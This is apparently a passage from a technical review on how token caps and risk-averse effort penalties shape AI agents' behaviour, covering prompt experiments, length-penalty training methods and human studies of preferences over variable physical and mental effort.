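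Telling agents about the cap didn't help. Their success rate was 2.8 points lower than that of agents given a neutral sentence instead, a difference small enough to be chance. Under a tighter cap, it was 4.2 points lower. Neither a running count of the remaining tokens nor any other wording made a useful difference. The neutral sentence raised the success rate by 7.2 points compared with no message, so without this placebo, the message about the cap would have wrongly appeared to help.

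The cap made effort far more predictable but results less so. The variance in the last column, which measures how often repeated runs of the same task disagreed about success, was roughly 1.5 times as high with a cap. Nabi and colleagues note that part of this increase follows arithmetically from the change in success rates. For a task with success probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is greatest at one half. If a cap reduces a task's success rate from 95% to 70%, that change alone raises the variance from 0.05 to 0.21, though the user still gets less consistent results.

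The experiment is good evidence about enforced caps on small repair tasks, but weaker evidence about other work, since the smaller model solved 11% of its tasks without a cap and none with one. A more capable model on a large software project might make better use of a stated budget, because it would have more decisions to plan.

The experiment can't show how an agent would behave with an effort penalty in its objective. Nobody had trained these models to value unused tokens, and exceeding the cap only ended the run. The agent also had only one way to work, so it never had to choose between a predictable plan and a variable one. The result still suggests that mentioning a budget in the prompt doesn't reliably have the effect of a penalty.

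### Training on cost, length and risk

Recent training methods come closer to a risk-averse effort penalty, though most leave out either effort or risk aversion. In *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (2026), Ma, Yue and colleagues trained agents to find information, fill in forms and move between web pages. They applied CVaR to losses from failed actions, but limited only the average number of requests and the average delay. They report that the full method completed 80.5% of tasks, compared with 72.3% without constraints, and made 6–8 requests per task instead of 10–12.

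These results may be unreliable. The paper gives the request limit as 12 in one place and 35 in another, and its printed objective gives the reward and the penalties the same sign when they should have opposite signs. Even if the figures are right, they don't show whether the agent avoided plans with a small chance of needing far more requests or time than usual.

Other work applies risk measures to a language model's reward. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that improves the average reward of the worst responses to each prompt, and *RiskPO* (2025) also bases training on the distribution of rewards. Subtracting a small length penalty from the reward wouldn't turn these into methods for avoiding long runs. If a correct answer earns 1 minus a small amount for length and a wrong answer earns 0, the worst tenth of rewards will mostly come from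 wrong answers, however short they are.

Several length penalties do respond to long answers in particular. The method in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* generates a group of answers to each problem and uses the median length of the correct ones as a target. An answer of length L above the target T receives a penalty of

$$\lambda\,\frac{L-T}{T}$$

and shorter answers receive none. This resembles the threshold penalty, except that the threshold moves. If every answer in the group were twice as long, the penalties would be the same, so the rule penalises answers that are long relative to the others. A group of equally long answers receives no penalty at all.

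*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) divides each correct answer's distance from the group's mean length by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. An answer one standard deviation above the mean therefore gets the same length penalty whether that is 10 extra tokens or 1,000. The bonuses for short answers exactly balance the penalties for long ones, so the formula doesn't penalise the spread itself. The method also gives any answer that exceeds the maximum length a reward of −1, which is lower than the reward for a wrong answer. This separately discourages answers in the extreme tail.

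*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) gives a reward only if the whole run stays within an effort limit. It applies this rule to the number of tokens a model uses for reasoning. Whether such a rule favours predictable plans depends on the limit. With a limit of 11 units, the steady plan always earns the reward, the risky plan earns it 95% of the time and the mixed plan half the time. With a limit of 8, the steady plan never earns it and the risky plan is the best choice.

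Some developers train models to hit an exact length. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reasoning model that receives a target, such as 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 tokens, and loses reward in proportion to how far its output is above or below that target. This directly rewards predictability, but it also rewards padding. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training another reasoning model with exact targets for about 300 steps, then with only a maximum length for about 100 more, so that the model would learn to control its length and then shorten its reasoning where possible.

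None of these experiments tests whether a risk-averse effort penalty makes an agent choose a predictable plan over a variable one, and there appears to be no published test that does. A direct test would give an agent a steady route and a riskier route to the same goal, along with a way to block the interruptions that cause the bad runs. It would then train copies of the agent under different penalties and record which route each copy takes and how often it blocks interruptions. Copies trained under more risk-averse penalties might choose the steady route more often, block more interruptions, or both.

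### How people respond to variable effort

Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert (2011), in *Risk-sensitivity and the mean-variance trade-off*, tested this kind of choice in people. Volunteers pushed a robotic handle against a spring-like force that grew with distance. They could accept a fixed push of 10 cm or gamble by aiming quickly at a small target, which shortened the push if they hit it and lengthened it if they missed. By changing the target's size and the distances, the researchers could alter the gamble's mean effort while keeping its variance nearly fixed. They found the mean at which each person was equally willing to take either option.

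Of the 14 people in the analysis, nine preferred variable effort, three were neutral and two avoided it. The typical person's choices correspond to a variance penalty with κ of about −0.1 when effort is measured in centimetres. That person would accept a gamble with the mixed plan's variance of 16 and an average push of about 11.5 cm instead of a certain push of 10 cm. An agent with the same attitude would choose the risky plan.

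Overconfidence may explain this, since the result of the gamble depended on the volunteers' own aim. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty* (Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert, 2010), found mostly risk-averse behaviour when the uncertainty was external. In that experiment, people steered a randomly moving virtual ball to a target and lost points for the final error and for the control they used.

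*The role of cognitive effort in subjective reward devaluation and risky decision-making* (Apps, Grima and colleagues, 2015) reports that most people also avoid variation in mental effort. Forty volunteers watched rapid streams of symbols and had to shift their attention from one side to the other. The safe option always required three shifts. The risky option had an equal chance of requiring two or four shifts or, in a wider gamble, one or five. For the same reward, people chose the risky option less than half the time, and they avoided the wider gamble more.

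In that experiment, disliking effort and disliking variable effort were separate traits. How much a person demanded for extra mental effort didn't predict how strongly they avoided the gamble. A designer who wants an agent to reflect a user's preferences would therefore have to learn λ and the degree of risk aversion separately.

People's willingness to risk extra effort may not be stable. In *Dopamine facilitates the translation of physical exertion into assessments of effort* (Padmanabhan, Casamento-Moran and colleagues, 2023), people with Parkinson's disease chose between a weak grip for certain and an equal chance of a strong grip or none. They took the gamble more often after taking medication that raises dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, but the medication did not clearly change their choices about money. Someone's attitude to financial risk may therefore be a poor guide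 to how they want an agent to treat uncertain effort.
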